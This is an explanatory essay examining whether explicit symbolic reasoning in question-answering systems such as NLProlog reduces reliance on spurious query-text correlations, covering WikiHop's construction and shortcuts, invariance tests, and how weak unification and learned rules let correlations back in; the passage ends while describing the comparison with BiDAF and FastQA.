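# Does explicit symbolic reasoning make question-answering models less sensitive to spurious correlations between query and text?

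## What the question means and what would count as an answer

NLProlog (Weber, Minervini and colleagues, 2019) is a question-answering system that extracts facts from documents and builds a proof from them for each answer. Its accuracy rose on a set of questions where two neural models lost accuracy. Its developers then conjectured that explicit reasoning could make NLProlog "less susceptible to spurious correlations between the query and supporting text".

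A question-answering system takes a question and some text and returns an answer. Many such systems are neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting numerical weights until their outputs match the known answers. The weights can end up encoding any regularity that helps with this, including spurious correlations, which predict the answer in a dataset but are not a reason why it is right. Explicit symbolic reasoning means deriving an answer by applying stated rules to stated facts, in steps that a person can inspect. The hope is that a system that must derive its answers this way will rely less on spurious correlations.

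### A question and its proof

A multi-hop question is one meant to require combining two or more facts, often from different documents. For example, answering "In which country is the Oktyabrsky Big Concert Hall?" may require one document that places the hall in Saint Petersburg and another that describes Saint Petersburg as a city in Russia. WikiHop, the collection of questions over Wikipedia articles that gave rise to the conjecture, contains many such questions. *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2017) introduces the collection with a similar example, in which the article on the Hanging Gardens places them in Mumbai and the article on Mumbai places the city in India. The system must pick India from a list that also includes Iran, Pakistan and Somalia.

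In logical notation the intended derivation for the concert hall looks like this:

```
Fact:        located_in(hall, Saint Petersburg)
Fact:        country(Saint Petersburg, Russia)
Rule:        country(X, Z)  if  located_in(X, Y) and country(Y, Z)
Conclusion:  country(hall, Russia)
```

A fact is a statement about particular things. A rule is an if-then statement whose variables, X, Y and Z, can stand for any suitable thing. A proof is a record of the rules the program applied to get from the facts to the conclusion, and of what it substituted for each variable.

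Backward chaining finds proofs by starting from the conclusion. The program turns a candidate answer into a goal, here `country(hall, Russia)`. This goal is not among the facts, so the program looks for a rule whose conclusion has the same form. It finds the one above and substitutes the hall for X and Russia for Z. The two conditions of the rule become new goals. The goal `located_in(hall, Y)` matches the fact about the hall, which fixes Y as Saint Petersburg. The other goal is then `country(Saint Petersburg, Russia)`, which is also a fact, so the proof is complete. For the candidate Finland, the same search fails because no fact puts Saint Petersburg in Finland.

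If the facts are true, the rule is sound and symbols must match exactly, a spurious correlation cannot affect the answer this procedure gives. The proof needs both facts, and it still succeeds if fifty sentences about other concert halls are added. This is the intuition behind the conjecture, and it is correct under those conditions. The doubt concerns the rest of the system, which has to turn prose into facts and supply the rules. NLProlog also accepts matches between symbols that are merely similar (weak unification).

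### Four shortcuts to the same answer

A shortcut is a way of answering that relies on a spurious correlation instead of the evidence. Several would produce "Russia" without the proof.

The system could, without reading the text, give the most frequent answer in the training data for that type of question. In the raw data for WikiHop, most country questions had the United States as their answer. Welbl and colleagues therefore left out articles about the United States and let no single answer account for more than 0.1% of the dataset. Choosing the candidate that had most often been right for that question type still scored 38.8% on the test questions, compared with 11.5% for a random choice.

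It could also pick the only candidate of the right type, such as the only country when the options are Russia, the hall's architect and the street it stands on. In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) show a WikiHop question about a man's employer in which a Mexican university is the only candidate that could employ anyone. They trained a model that saw the question and candidates but no documents. It reached 59.7% on WikiHop's development questions, compared with 64.8% for the best of three published systems that read the documents. They suggest that the model relied on answer type, though it may also have found other links between questions and candidates.

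A system can also guess the answer from a document that usually appears with it. Welbl and colleagues gathered the documents for WikiHop by following links between articles, so the same heavily linked articles kept appearing with the same answers. When the article on London was present, the answer was probably the United Kingdom, whatever the question. Before any filtering, simply counting such pairings answered 74.6% of the questions. Welbl and colleagues then removed every question containing a document-answer pair that had occurred more than 20 times, which shrank the training set from about 528,000 questions to 44,000 and cut the counting method's score to 36.7%. This shortcut is hard to see from outside because the same document can be both evidence and a cue. In the concert hall example, the article on Saint Petersburg is part of the evidence, but a system could use it as a cue without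 reading past the title.

Finally, the system could look for a sentence that shares words with the question. Suppose a third document mentions "the big concert halls of Russia". A system that picks the sentence with the most words in common and returns the country named there would be right without working out which city the hall is in. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, describe a case from HotpotQA, another multi-hop collection built on Wikipedia. The question asks what the IFFHS, a football statistics body, voted the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel to be in 1992. Only one sentence in the documents mentions an IFFHS vote in 1992, so a system can answer without knowing who the father is. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 chained questions like this one and found such a shortcut in 26. Chen and Durrett measured something similar with a model that scored each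 sentence separately and so could not combine two of them. It picked a sentence containing the answer for 66.1% of WikiHop questions, although finding the right sentence is easier than giving the answer.

Of these shortcuts, only word matching relies on a spurious correlation between the question and the supporting text, which is the kind the 2019 conjecture is about. A model can guess by frequency or answer type without the text, and it can use the document cue without the question. A system could well resist word matching and still be susceptible to the other shortcuts.

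Using these cues is not always a mistake. A question that asks for a country needs a country as its answer, and a sentence about the concert hall will nearly always share words with a question about it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) makes the distinction exact with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the right answer would change if only the feature were changed. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different answer would change the right answer to the one being considered. The paper defines a feature's spuriousness as one minus its sufficiency. A director's name in a film review scores low on both measures, and a good system should ignore it. The word "not" is often necessary and seldom sufficient, so a good system has to use it together with the words around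 it. By the same reasoning, how often Russia was the answer to earlier questions is irrelevant to where the hall is, whereas being a country is necessary. Using the answer type is a shortcut only when the system doesn't also check which country is correct.

### Accuracy, inspectability and sensitivity

People who favour symbolic systems tend to claim together that the systems answer more questions correctly, that a person can inspect their steps, and that their answers depend less on spurious correlations. The question here is only about the third claim, sensitivity, which neither of the other two implies.

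Higher accuracy can reflect greater reliance on spurious correlations, because a system gains marks by using them when the test questions contain the same correlations as the training questions. Accuracy also does not prove that a model took the intended steps. Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, gave three recent language models questions from MuSiQue, a multi-hop collection designed to resist shortcuts, and the models averaged 87.4% correct. The researchers then removed one required piece of evidence at a time. On questions the models had answered correctly, a removal made them fail only 27.4% of the time. When they still answered correctly without the evidence, they could have used memory, an unnoticed second route through the text or a surface cue, so the figure does not directly measure reliance on spurious correlations.

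One method can also be less sensitive than another to altered wording and still be less accurate on the altered problems. Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025), in *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, compared language models that reason in words with the same models used only to translate a problem into logic for a separate solver. They tested both on a set of logic problems and on a version in which other researchers had earlier swapped nouns in the premises for implausible ones, leaving the logic intact. With one small model, Mistral 7B, accuracy fell from 87.7% to 61.7% when the model reasoned step by step in words, and from 60.5% to 56.8% when it used the solver.

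Inspectable steps are no guarantee either, because a readable step can still be wrong about the world. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-driving car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Training rewards the car for stopping at the right moments. Since both conditions lead to the same action, its "red light" detector may learn to fire for pedestrians too. The car then stops correctly for a pedestrian but gives a nonexistent red light as its reason. This error becomes harmful once the rules change, for instance to let the car proceed in an emergency if no pedestrian is in the way.

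Weber and colleagues print the proof by which their system, NLProlog, concluded that the same concert hall is in Russia. The system represents each name as a list of numbers, and it had learned such similar lists for the hall and Saint Petersburg that it could treat one as the other, without using a rule about buildings and cities. Anyone can read that step and object to it, which is a real advantage over a neural network. But readers can't tell from the proof whether the similarity came from the evidence or from some accident of the data.

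### The ideal test

*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) distinguishes two ways researchers use the word "spurious", and what a test has to do depends on which one is meant. In the first sense, any single feature of the input that predicts the answer on its own is spurious, because understanding language should require more than one feature. In the second, a correlation is spurious when it has no direct causal explanation. The causal sense suits the present question better because researchers can break the correlation and observe what happens to the answers.

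*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) gives two conditions for a correlation to be spurious in the causal sense. Some factor must carry information about both the input and the answer in the training data, and its link with the answer must not be guaranteed to hold elsewhere. The paper's example is a program that diagnoses patients from the notes of several hospitals. Hospitals differ in their writing habits and in how common the illness is, so the program learns to use formatting marks to make its diagnoses and becomes less accurate at a new hospital. An invariance test changes such a factor without changing the correct answer, and checks whether the program's answer stays the same.

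For the concert hall, an ideal test would start from a training collection in which the sentence sharing most words with the question usually names the right country. At test time the experimenters would leave the two evidence sentences exactly as they were and rewrite only the third document, so that it mentions "the big concert halls of Finland". The right answer is still Russia. They would give both versions to two systems with the same training questions, the same component for reading facts out of text and the same candidates. The systems would differ only in the reasoner: one builds a proof from the facts, the other feeds them to a neural network. Writing A for accuracy, the quantity of interest is

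(A_neural, intact − A_neural, broken) − (A_symbolic, intact − A_symbolic, broken),

where "intact" and "broken" describe the correlation. A clearly positive value would support the conjecture for that correlation.

However, a small drop proves little on its own, because a system that answered "Russia" to everything would show no drop on this question, and one that guessed at random would show none on average. The experimenters therefore also need what Feder and colleagues call a sensitivity test, which checks whether a system responds to the evidence. They would change the hall's location to Helsinki in the documents, leave the misleading cue alone, and see whether the answer changes to match. They also need to compare systems of similar accuracy, or to count only the questions that each system got right at the start.

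It is hard to edit an example so that only the shortcut changes. Feder and colleagues warn that rewriting an example to remove one shortcut may introduce another. Jiang and Bansal addressed this risk in their additions to HotpotQA. The titles of their invented documents appeared nowhere else in the context, so a model could have learned to ignore those documents. For each one, they added another document containing the same title. The size of the drop in score also depends on the choice of edit. Joshi and colleagues tested a language model, RoBERTa-large, on pairs of sentences that share most of their words although the second does not follow from the first. It scored 93.6% on such pairs from ordinary data and 56.2% on pairs from a purpose-built challenge set. The challenge set also required grammatical knowledge that the training data rarely exercised, so word overlap cannot explain the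 whole difference.

### How near the existing evidence comes

The comparison that prompted the conjecture falls short of this standard. Weber and colleagues did not alter any correlation, and NLProlog differs from the neural models it was compared with in how it reads and represents text as well as in how it reasons. Their ablation, which retrained NLProlog without its rules, isolates the effect of the reasoner much better. But they measured only accuracy, so the ablation can show whether the rules help, not whether they make the model less sensitive to spurious correlations.

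Experiments in which researchers plant or control the spurious correlation come closest to answering the question. *Reasoning in Transformers* (Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson, 2024) uses logic puzzles in which the number of rules correlates with whether a statement is true. A neural classifier scored 98.6% on puzzles like those it had trained on and 72.7% on a set balanced to remove the correlation. A system in which a neural network proposes each step and a symbolic module carries it out scored above 99.8% on both. The gap is large, but the puzzles come with their facts and rules ready-made, and the symbolic system also trained on worked proof steps, while the classifier saw only true-or-false labels.

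Marconato and colleagues survey a different kind of evidence, theory that establishes when a system with correct rules can learn the wrong meanings for its symbols and still answer correctly. The theory does not settle how often this happens in question answering.

Tests that add or remove text meet the requirement for evidence rather well. Jiang and Bansal added documents that lead word matching to a wrong answer but leave the true answer valid. Their baseline's exact-match score fell from 42.3% to 26.7%, and the score of a model built to take two reasoning steps fell from 47.7% to 34.7%. But both models are entirely neural, as are the language models that Tao and colleagues tested, so the results are evidence about multi-step design and not about symbolic rules.

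Comparisons of a language model with and without a logic solver, such as that of Bansal and colleagues, have the fairest pairing because both systems use the same language model. However, the changes they cover are limited to implausible nouns, which test whether a model relies on associations remembered from training. A system that doesn't rely on them could still be misled by a sentence that happens to repeat the question's words.

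## How a prover answers questions from text, and where correlations can enter

NLProlog uses backward chaining, as in the concert hall proof, but it works from sentences instead of ready-made logical facts. Earlier systems such as COGEX (2003) translated each sentence into logic for their provers. Weber and colleagues considered that translation brittle, so they kept the sentences as they were and trained a neural network to measure how similar a sentence is to the relation in the question. This makes the prover usable on ordinary prose, but learned associations then affect which proofs succeed.

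### From sentences to facts

NLProlog first runs spaCy, a standard language-processing library, to find the entities in each document, such as people, places and organisations. Whenever two entities occur in the same sentence, it stores a triple: one entity, the sentence with both names blanked out, and the other entity. Suppose the documents for the concert hall question contain two useful sentences and an irrelevant one about a visiting orchestra. The triples could be:

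```
(hall, "ENT1 is a venue in ENT2", Saint Petersburg)
(Saint Petersburg, "ENT1 is a city in ENT2", Russia)
(hall, "ENT1 hosted an orchestra from ENT2", Finland)
```

The blanked sentence has the same role as `located_in` in the logical notation. Weber and colleagues also tried tools that extract a relation phrase from each sentence, but these missed so many facts that accuracy fell.

The question becomes a goal with a gap, `country(hall, X)`, and NLProlog tries each candidate in place of X. Weber and colleagues trained the system on one relation at a time. For a model that handles only `country` questions, only the entity, the candidates and the documents change from one question to the next.

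### Similarity in place of identity

None of the three sentences is identical to the relation `country`, so exact matching would fail at once. NLProlog instead gives every relation, sentence and entity an embedding, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. For sentences, a pre-trained model called Sent2Vec supplies a fixed starting point, and a small neural network on top of it changes during training. The similarity of two symbols x and y depends on the angle θ between their arrows:

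s(x, y) = ½ (1 + cos θ)

Arrows that point the same way score 1, perpendicular arrows 0.5 and opposite arrows 0.

Weak unification uses these scores to match two expressions. It starts from a score of 1 and compares the relations, then the entities in each position. Identical symbols leave the score unchanged, and an empty variable accepts whatever stands opposite it at no cost. Any other pair can lower the score, and Weber and colleagues allow two ways of combining the similarities into a proof score:

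S = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ  or  S = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

A candidate's score is the score of its best proof, and the candidate with the highest score is the answer.

Since almost any two symbols are similar to some degree, the number of possible proofs is enormous. To limit the search, NLProlog abandons a proof once its score falls below 0.5 and searches to a depth of at most three. After finding one proof of a candidate, it also drops any partial proof that already scores lower, which is safe because further matches can never raise a score. The 0.5 threshold is lenient. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular, so a single match between unrelated symbols scores about 0.5 and may well pass.

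The rules come from templates. For their experiments Weber and colleagues supplied six rules, two of each of these forms:

```
p(X, Y)  if  q(X, Y)
p(X, Y)  if  q(Y, X)
p(X, Z)  if  q(X, Y) and r(Y, Z)
```

Each rule has its own p, q and r. These relations start as random embeddings and gain meaning as training moves them towards the embeddings of real relations and sentences. The last form fits the concert hall example if p ends up near `country`, q near sentences that place a building in a city, and r near sentences that place a city in a country. *End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (Rocktäschel and Riedel, 2017) introduced this way of learning rules with the Neural Theorem Prover, a system for filling gaps in databases of facts.

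### A sound proof that loses

The similarities below are invented, to show how the scoring works. All entities match exactly, so only the relations affect the scores.

| Proof | Similarities (invented) | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, by the rule with two conditions | `country` and p: 0.95; "is a venue in" and q: 0.90; "is a city in" and r: 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Finland, from the orchestra sentence alone | `country` and "hosted an orchestra from": 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

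If NLProlog multiplies the scores, it answers Finland, even though every match in the proof for Russia is closer than the single match in the proof for Finland. Multiplication puts longer proofs at a disadvantage, and multi-hop questions need longer proofs. Taking the minimum score instead removes that disadvantage, and NLProlog answers Russia. But if the orchestra sentence had a similarity of 0.92, the answer would be Finland under either method. A similarity of 0.80 also doesn't require a close match in meaning, since it corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees.

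Training is supposed to correct such errors. Writing p(c) for the score of candidate c and a for the right answer, the loss that training reduces is

L = −log p(a) − log(1 − max p(c)),

where the maximum runs over the wrong candidates. With the product scores above, the loss is −log 0.77 − log 0.20, or about 1.87. If training lowers the similarity between `country` and the orchestra sentence to 0.60, the loss falls to about 1.18 and Russia wins. However, the loss depends only on the candidates' scores. It contains no term for whether the winning proof used the right sentences.

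### The case for the conjecture

This design gives reason to believe the conjecture. To answer "Finland", the prover needs a chain of matches from the hall to Finland. The misleading document in the ideal test described earlier mentions "the big concert halls of Finland". NLProlog would store nothing from a sentence in which Finland is the only entity, because a triple needs two. If the sentence also named Helsinki, the triple would connect Helsinki with Finland, but the prover would still need a chain from the hall to Helsinki. As long as entities must match exactly, such sentences can't prove that the hall is in Finland, however many there are.

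A prover is also less able to guess answers by how frequent they were in training. A candidate's score comes only from the matches in its proofs, with no separate term for how often that candidate was right in training, and a candidate that no chain reaches cannot win. When match scores are multiplied, a chain of loosely related sentences scores lower as it grows. Five matches at 0.87 give just under 0.5, which is low enough for the search to abandon the chain. The same six rules are also used for every question about a relation, so they can encode little about particular questions.

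The argument weakens as a match becomes less reliable evidence that a sentence states the relation.

### Where correlations can enter

Correlations can first enter when triples are formed, because any two entities in the same sentence form a triple. A sentence with n entities produces n(n − 1)/2 triples, or 45 for a sentence that lists ten. Weber and colleagues give the example of a sentence that states where Socrates was born and who his father was. One of its three triples links Athens to the father, Sophronicus, although the sentence states no relation between them. Similarly, every sentence that names both the hall and a country provides a one-step proof for that country. If such countries are usually the right answer in the training data, the network can reduce its loss by making almost any sentence similar to `country`. The answer would then depend on which country appears in a sentence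 with the hall, which is a query-text correlation.

NLProlog's errors show some sign of this. Weber and colleagues examined 55 questions that it got wrong and at least one neural model got right. In 22% of them, NLProlog had found the correct entities but relied on a sentence that did not express the relation.

Correlations can also enter through the learned similarities. The version of Sent2Vec that Weber and colleagues used for WikiHop builds a sentence's embedding from its individual words, so two sentences can be similar because they share a topic or vocabulary rather than because they state the same thing. The relation in the question starts with a random embedding, so a sentence containing the word "country" is not automatically closer to a relation about countries. Training determines which words bring a sentence closer to the relation, and these can be any words that happen to occur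 with right answers.

The prover can bypass the rules altogether by matching similar entities, as in the printed proof that treated the hall as Saint Petersburg. In the invented example, suppose that the hall and Saint Petersburg had a similarity of 0.88, and `country` and "is a city in" had a similarity of 0.92. Their product, 0.81, would beat the score of the proof for Finland. Weber and colleagues found that NLProlog often combined facts in this way instead of applying a rule with two conditions. Weak matching also affects proofs that do use such a rule. Once the variable Y stands for Saint Petersburg, the next fact can be about any entity with a similar embedding, so the chain can pass from one city to another even if no sentence connects them. Wrongly matched entities accounted for 49% of the 55 errors.

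Rules can express correlations just as readily as sound inferences. *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of systems that combine logic with learning, has an example in which training the embeddings of a Neural Theorem Prover amounts to learning this rule:

```
mother(X, Y)  if  child(Y, X)
```

The rule is wrong whenever X is the father. In a dataset without fathers it would never fail, so training would not penalize it. NLProlog showed a similar pattern on questions about musicians' record labels, where it relied too heavily on choosing a label from the artist's own country. Weber and colleagues count this as an entity-matching error, but the two-condition template could also express it as a rule that links artist to country and country to label.

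Finally, taking the maximum over proofs lets one accidental match outweigh any amount of sound evidence. Irrelevant sentences have no effect under exact matching, but under weak unification, any sentence that mentions the hall and a wrong country could produce a high-scoring proof. If each of fifty such sentences independently had a 2% chance of beating the sound proof, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

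Taking the maximum also affects what the system learns. Suppose the visiting orchestra had come from Russia. Russia would then have two proofs, scoring 0.80 and 0.77 by multiplication, and only the higher score would enter the loss. Training would therefore strengthen the link between `country` and hosting an orchestra, but would not adjust the sound proof.

De Jong and Sha (2019), in *Neural Theorem Provers Do Not Learn Rules Without Exploration*, showed that this can happen in practice. They generated artificial datasets with a known rule built in and trained the Neural Theorem Prover on them, a system that takes the minimum score within a proof and the maximum over proofs. When the rule had two conditions about the same pair of entities, the prover recovered it in only 2% of runs. It still predicted facts fairly well, scoring 0.89 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking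 gives 1. De Jong and Sha propose that the prover had matched related relations directly. For example, it can prove that Emily has a sibling by treating `HasSibling` and `HasBrother` as nearly the same relation. If that proof starts with a higher score than the proof that uses the rule connecting them, the rule may never be updated.

Two further results support this explanation. In the simplest setting, the scores of the correct rule and the direct match had a correlation of −0.85 at the end of training, so when one was high, the other tended to be low. De Jong and Sha then changed the training to update the two best proofs of every type, including lower-scoring types. Recovery of the two-condition rule rose from 2% to 92%, and the score for predicting facts rose from 0.89 to 0.98.

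These experiments did not involve text or spurious correlations, and NLProlog starts with sentence embeddings that already carry some meaning. But its rules are also initialized randomly, and it also trains only on the best proof of a candidate, so it could fail in the same way. The experiments also show that a prover can predict facts fairly well without learning the rule that would justify them.

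### Two other designs

A prover that requires exact matches avoids several of these problems. *LP-LM* (2025) uses a hand-written grammar to turn each sentence into a logical term, which it stores. Given the statement "the black bird flies bravely", it can answer how the black bird flies by ordinary unification with the stored term. It uses no learned similarity, so it cannot select a sentence just because the sentence resembles the question. However, the grammar must cover both sentences and give them compatible terms, so the system can fail on a paraphrase that uses a different verb. If a neural network did the translation instead, correlations could enter at that step, before the proof begins.

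In the system that Enström and colleagues tested on logic puzzles, a neural network reads the facts and rules and writes out the rule to apply next. A symbolic module checks that the rule exists and that its conditions hold, applies it and returns the updated puzzle to the network. If the rule doesn't apply, the module leaves the puzzle unchanged and the network has to propose another. A correlation can therefore influence which step the network proposes, but the module rejects any invalid step. The network also decides when to stop and declare the statement true or false, and a correlation could influence that decision too. It stopped too early in fewer than 0.03% of proofs on any test set. The module can check each step exactly because these puzzles state every fact and rule explicitly. NLProlog has no exact way to check whether a sentence about an orchestra gives the location of a hall.

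### What soft matching must satisfy to behave like logic

Later researchers asked which properties a similarity score needs if proofs are to keep their logical meaning. Most of them call weak unification "soft unification". Maene and De Raedt (2023), in *Soft-Unification in Deep Probabilistic Logic*, propose four:

- Two programs that are logically equivalent should give every query the same score.
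- Replacing a direct match with a detour through a third symbol should not raise a proof's score.
- It should be possible for one symbol to lie between two others, as grey lies between white and black.
- Training should be able to adjust every proof of a query, not just the best one.

The Neural Theorem Prover has only the third property. It can score the same statement differently under equivalent programs, as the similarities that Maene and De Raedt use for colours show. These are 0.5 for white and grey, 0.5 for grey and black, and 0.25 for white and black. One program has a general rule that every colour equals itself. Another lists the same information as separate facts: white equals white, grey equals grey, black equals black. For the false statement "white equals black", the program with the general rule gives a score of 0.25. With the list, the prover can also match the statement to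 "grey equals grey", at a similarity of 0.5 on each side. The prover takes the minimum within a proof and the maximum over proofs, so the score doubles to 0.5.

Maene and De Raedt prove that a system which combines scores by taking the minimum cannot both rule out detours that score higher than the direct match and allow symbols to lie between others. They instead combine scores as probabilities and define similarity as s(x, y) = e^(−d(x, y)), where d is a distance. A detour from x to z through y then scores e^(−(d(x, y) + d(y, z))). The two legs together are never shorter than the direct distance, so the detour can never score higher than the direct match.

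NLProlog's formula does not have this property, even when scores multiply. If three arrows lie in a plane, each 30 degrees from the next, the neighbouring pairs have a similarity of 0.933 and the outer pair, 60 degrees apart, has 0.75. Going through the middle arrow gives 0.933 × 0.933, or 0.87. NLProlog's simplest template makes such a detour possible. If training gave p and q the same embedding, halfway between `country` and the orchestra sentence, the rule would mean only that p holds if p holds. That adds no information, but it could raise the score of the proof for Finland from 0.75 to 0.87, above the sound proof's 0.77. In the terms of *Approximate Unification with Fuzzy Relations* (Turcuman, 2024), such a measure is a proximity relation but not a similarity relation, which must also satisfy a condition that rules out these gains.

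To test whether the properties matter in practice, Maene and De Raedt built DeepSoftLog, a prover that has all four, and ran it on a small database of countries. One task was to infer that France is in Europe from the facts that France borders Belgium and Belgium is in Europe. DeepSoftLog scored 97.7 out of 100. The score fell to 23.7 when they replaced its probabilities with minimum and maximum, and to 28.3 when they used a similarity function that rewards detours. The properties matter to DeepSoftLog, but the size of the drops depends on the rest of its design. The Neural Theorem Prover, which lacks three of the properties, scored 87.4 on the same task.

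Even DeepSoftLog treats each similarity as an independent chance that two symbols are the same, so A can be the same as B, and B the same as C, without A being the same as C. In *Embeddings as Probabilistic Equivalence in Logic Programs* (2025), Maene and Tsamoura remove this inconsistency by assigning probabilities to whole groupings of symbols, in which A is always the same as C if both are the same as B. They report results up to 42% higher than those of earlier provers, including DeepSoftLog. Training also remains difficult. In *Improving Soft Unification with Knowledge Graph Embedding Methods* (2025), Cui, Peng and colleagues still describe neural theorem provers as having poorly structured embeddings and updating too few proofs during training. They improve accuracy and speed by borrowing methods from neural models of fact databases.

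Another weakness of similarity is that it is symmetric, whereas one sentence can support another without the reverse being true. "Saint Petersburg is a city in Russia" implies that Saint Petersburg is in Russia, but being in Russia does not make something a city. *NELLIE* (2022) replaces similarity with a neural model that estimates whether one sentence follows from another. This provides a better basis for rejecting the orchestra sentence, since hosting an orchestra from Finland does not imply being in Finland. But such models can also rely on spurious correlations, as the word-overlap results of Joshi and colleagues suggest.

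Better matching also doesn't ensure that the learned rules are true. The task about France rewards a prover for learning that a country lies on the same continent as its neighbour. This rule usually gives the right answer, but a shared border doesn't determine a country's continent. Egypt borders Israel, so the rule would place Egypt in Asia. A prover could satisfy all four properties and make no faulty matches, yet still apply this rule.

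## The WikiHop result behind the conjecture

The conjecture rests on a single comparison. Weber and colleagues tested NLProlog and two neural models on several hundred WikiHop questions. They then kept only the questions for which human annotators agreed that the texts contained the answer, and looked at how each system's accuracy changed. Interpreting that change requires knowing where the questions came from and what the annotators judged.

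### From database entries to questions

Welbl and colleagues made WikiHop's questions from entries in Wikidata, a database of facts that accompanies Wikipedia. Each entry has an item, a property and an answer, as in (Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, India), and the question leaves out the answer. The researchers dropped every question whose answer appeared in the item's own article, so that a system would have to look elsewhere.

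To gather the documents, a program started from the item's article and followed links to other articles, in chains of up to three. It kept only the first paragraph of each article. If the answer was a country, every country the program reached became a candidate. The program kept the articles leading to wrong countries as well as those leading to the right one. If it never reached the right answer, Welbl and colleagues discarded the question. An average training question has about 14 documents and 20 candidates. There are 43,738 questions for training, 5,129 for validation and 2,451 for testing, covering 277 properties.

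This procedure guarantees that links connect the item to the answer, but not that the texts state the fact. Welbl and colleagues checked how often they did in a sample of 100 validation questions. In 45%, several documents together implied one answer or at least made it likely. In another 26%, the documents supported more than one candidate. For example, they supported both Suffolk and England as the administrative area of West Suffolk. A single document was enough for 9%. In the remaining 20%, the answer did not follow from the documents or conflicted with them.

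### The shortcuts that remained

The document cue described earlier was very common before filtering. For instance, 7.6% of all training questions included the article explaining what a biological species is and had "taxon" as the right answer. Filtering halved the score from using this cue. It had much less effect on choosing the most common right answer for each property, which scored 41.2% before and 38.8% after. A third method, which searched for the document that best matched the words of the question and a candidate, fell from 43.8% to 25.6%. All three methods still did much better than random choice.

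A trained model can exploit more of these regularities at once. Chen and Durrett trained a model without any documents, and it scored 59.7%, higher than the 56.0% of a published system that did read them. The two models they trained with access to the documents scored 61.3% and 61.8%, only about two points more than their model without them.

In their single-sentence test, even a model simpler than the one described earlier picked a sentence containing the answer for 60.9% of questions, compared with 6.5% for random choice.

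Welbl and colleagues also made a masked version of WikiHop, which replaces each candidate's name with an arbitrary placeholder such as "MASK7". The placeholders change from question to question, so a system cannot learn that a particular name is often the right answer. On this version, choosing the most frequent answer scored 12.0%, about the same as guessing. Weber and colleagues used the ordinary version, which keeps the names and the cues they carry.

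### What the annotators judged

Welbl and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check the validation questions. Three workers judged each question. They saw the question and its official answer written as a fact, along with the chain of documents leading to that answer. They marked whether the fact "follows" from the texts, is "likely" or "does not follow", and whether it took one document or several to establish it. They also marked whether they already knew the fact, which they did only 4.6% of the time.

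For 9.5% of the questions, the three workers gave three different verdicts. Among the rest, the majority verdict was "follows" for 59.8%, "likely" for 14.2% and "does not follow" for 25.9%. The workers' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.253. This statistic corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is how often two annotators of the same question agree, and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance, given how common each verdict is. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. As a rough guide, if each verdict were as common among individual annotators as among the majority decisions, Pₑ would be about 45% and P about 59%. All three annotators would then have given the same verdict on roughly four questions in ten.

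The annotators agreed only slightly better on how many documents a question needed, with a kappa of 0.281. Among questions whose majority verdict was "follows" or "likely", they marked 44.1% as needing just one document. Some of these needed background knowledge instead of a second document. For example, one question asks for the citizenship of Witold Cichy. His article calls him a Polish footballer, so a person can answer "Poland" without the second document, which says that his birthplace is in Poland.

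Welbl and colleagues used the same kind of judgments to define a validated test set, made up of the test questions that at least two of three workers marked both as following from the texts and as needing several documents. The test questions were not public, so Weber and colleagues used the validation questions and kept only those for which all the annotators agreed that the texts contained the answer. They mention no condition on the number of documents, so this subset probably includes questions that a single document can answer.

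The workers also had an easier task than the models because they saw only the relevant chain of documents. When Welbl and colleagues gave the two neural models only that chain, accuracy on the test questions rose from 42.9% to 57.9% for one and from 25.7% to 44.5% for the other. A unanimous verdict therefore means the evidence is present and clear, but a system may still have trouble finding it among the other documents.

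### Why the subset looks like a test of shortcuts

If the documents do not support the official answer, a system can get the question right only through luck, prior knowledge or a shortcut. Leaving out such questions should therefore help a system that relies on evidence.

Suppose 70 of 100 questions have clear evidence and 30 do not. One system derives its answers from the evidence and gets 63 of the 70 right, but only 3 of the 30. Another relies on a shortcut that works two-thirds of the time on either kind of question. Both score about 66% overall, but on the 70 clear questions the first scores 90% and the second still scores about 66%.

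This reasoning explains why NLProlog might do better on the unanimous subset, but not why the neural models would do worse. A system that relies on shortcuts would lose accuracy only if the shortcuts worked less well when the evidence is clear. Results on the validated test set suggest the opposite. Choosing the most frequent answer scored 44.2% there, against 38.8% on the full test set, and counting document-answer pairs scored 41.7% against 36.7%. Matching words gained the most, rising from 25.6% to 36.7%, while random guessing barely changed.

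That last gain matters because word matching is the method closest to a query-text correlation. Word matching may do better on these questions because a text that clearly supports an answer tends to use the question's words. But the validated test set covers all of WikiHop's properties, and shortcuts could work differently on the four that Weber and colleagues studied.

### NLProlog against two neural models

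The four properties were publisher, developer, country and record label. Weber and colleagues chose them because each question should have only one right answer and many needed several documents. NLProlog used a separate model for each property, with training sets ranging from 267 questions (developer) to 2,305 (record label). Together the four properties have 560 validation questions, about a ninth of the full validation set.

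For comparison they used two neural networks, BiDAF (Bidirectional Attention Flow), published in 2016, and FastQA, published in 2017. Both read all the documents as one long text and select the answer from it. FastQA has a simpler design than BiDAF, which relates the question to the text through several layers. Such models can benefit greatly from words that appear in both the question and the text. Welbl and colleagues cite a finding from the FastQA paper that marking these words improved a baseline model's accuracy by a relative 27.9%. That result came from earlier questions, which usually needed only one passage.

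Neither network uses the list of candidates, so either can return a phrase that is not on it. To make the comparison fairer, Weber and colleagues used Sent2Vec, the sentence-embedding model that NLProlog also uses, to find the candidate most similar to the returned phrase. They also trained one version of BiDAF on all of WikiHop, in case there were too few questions about a single property to train it well.

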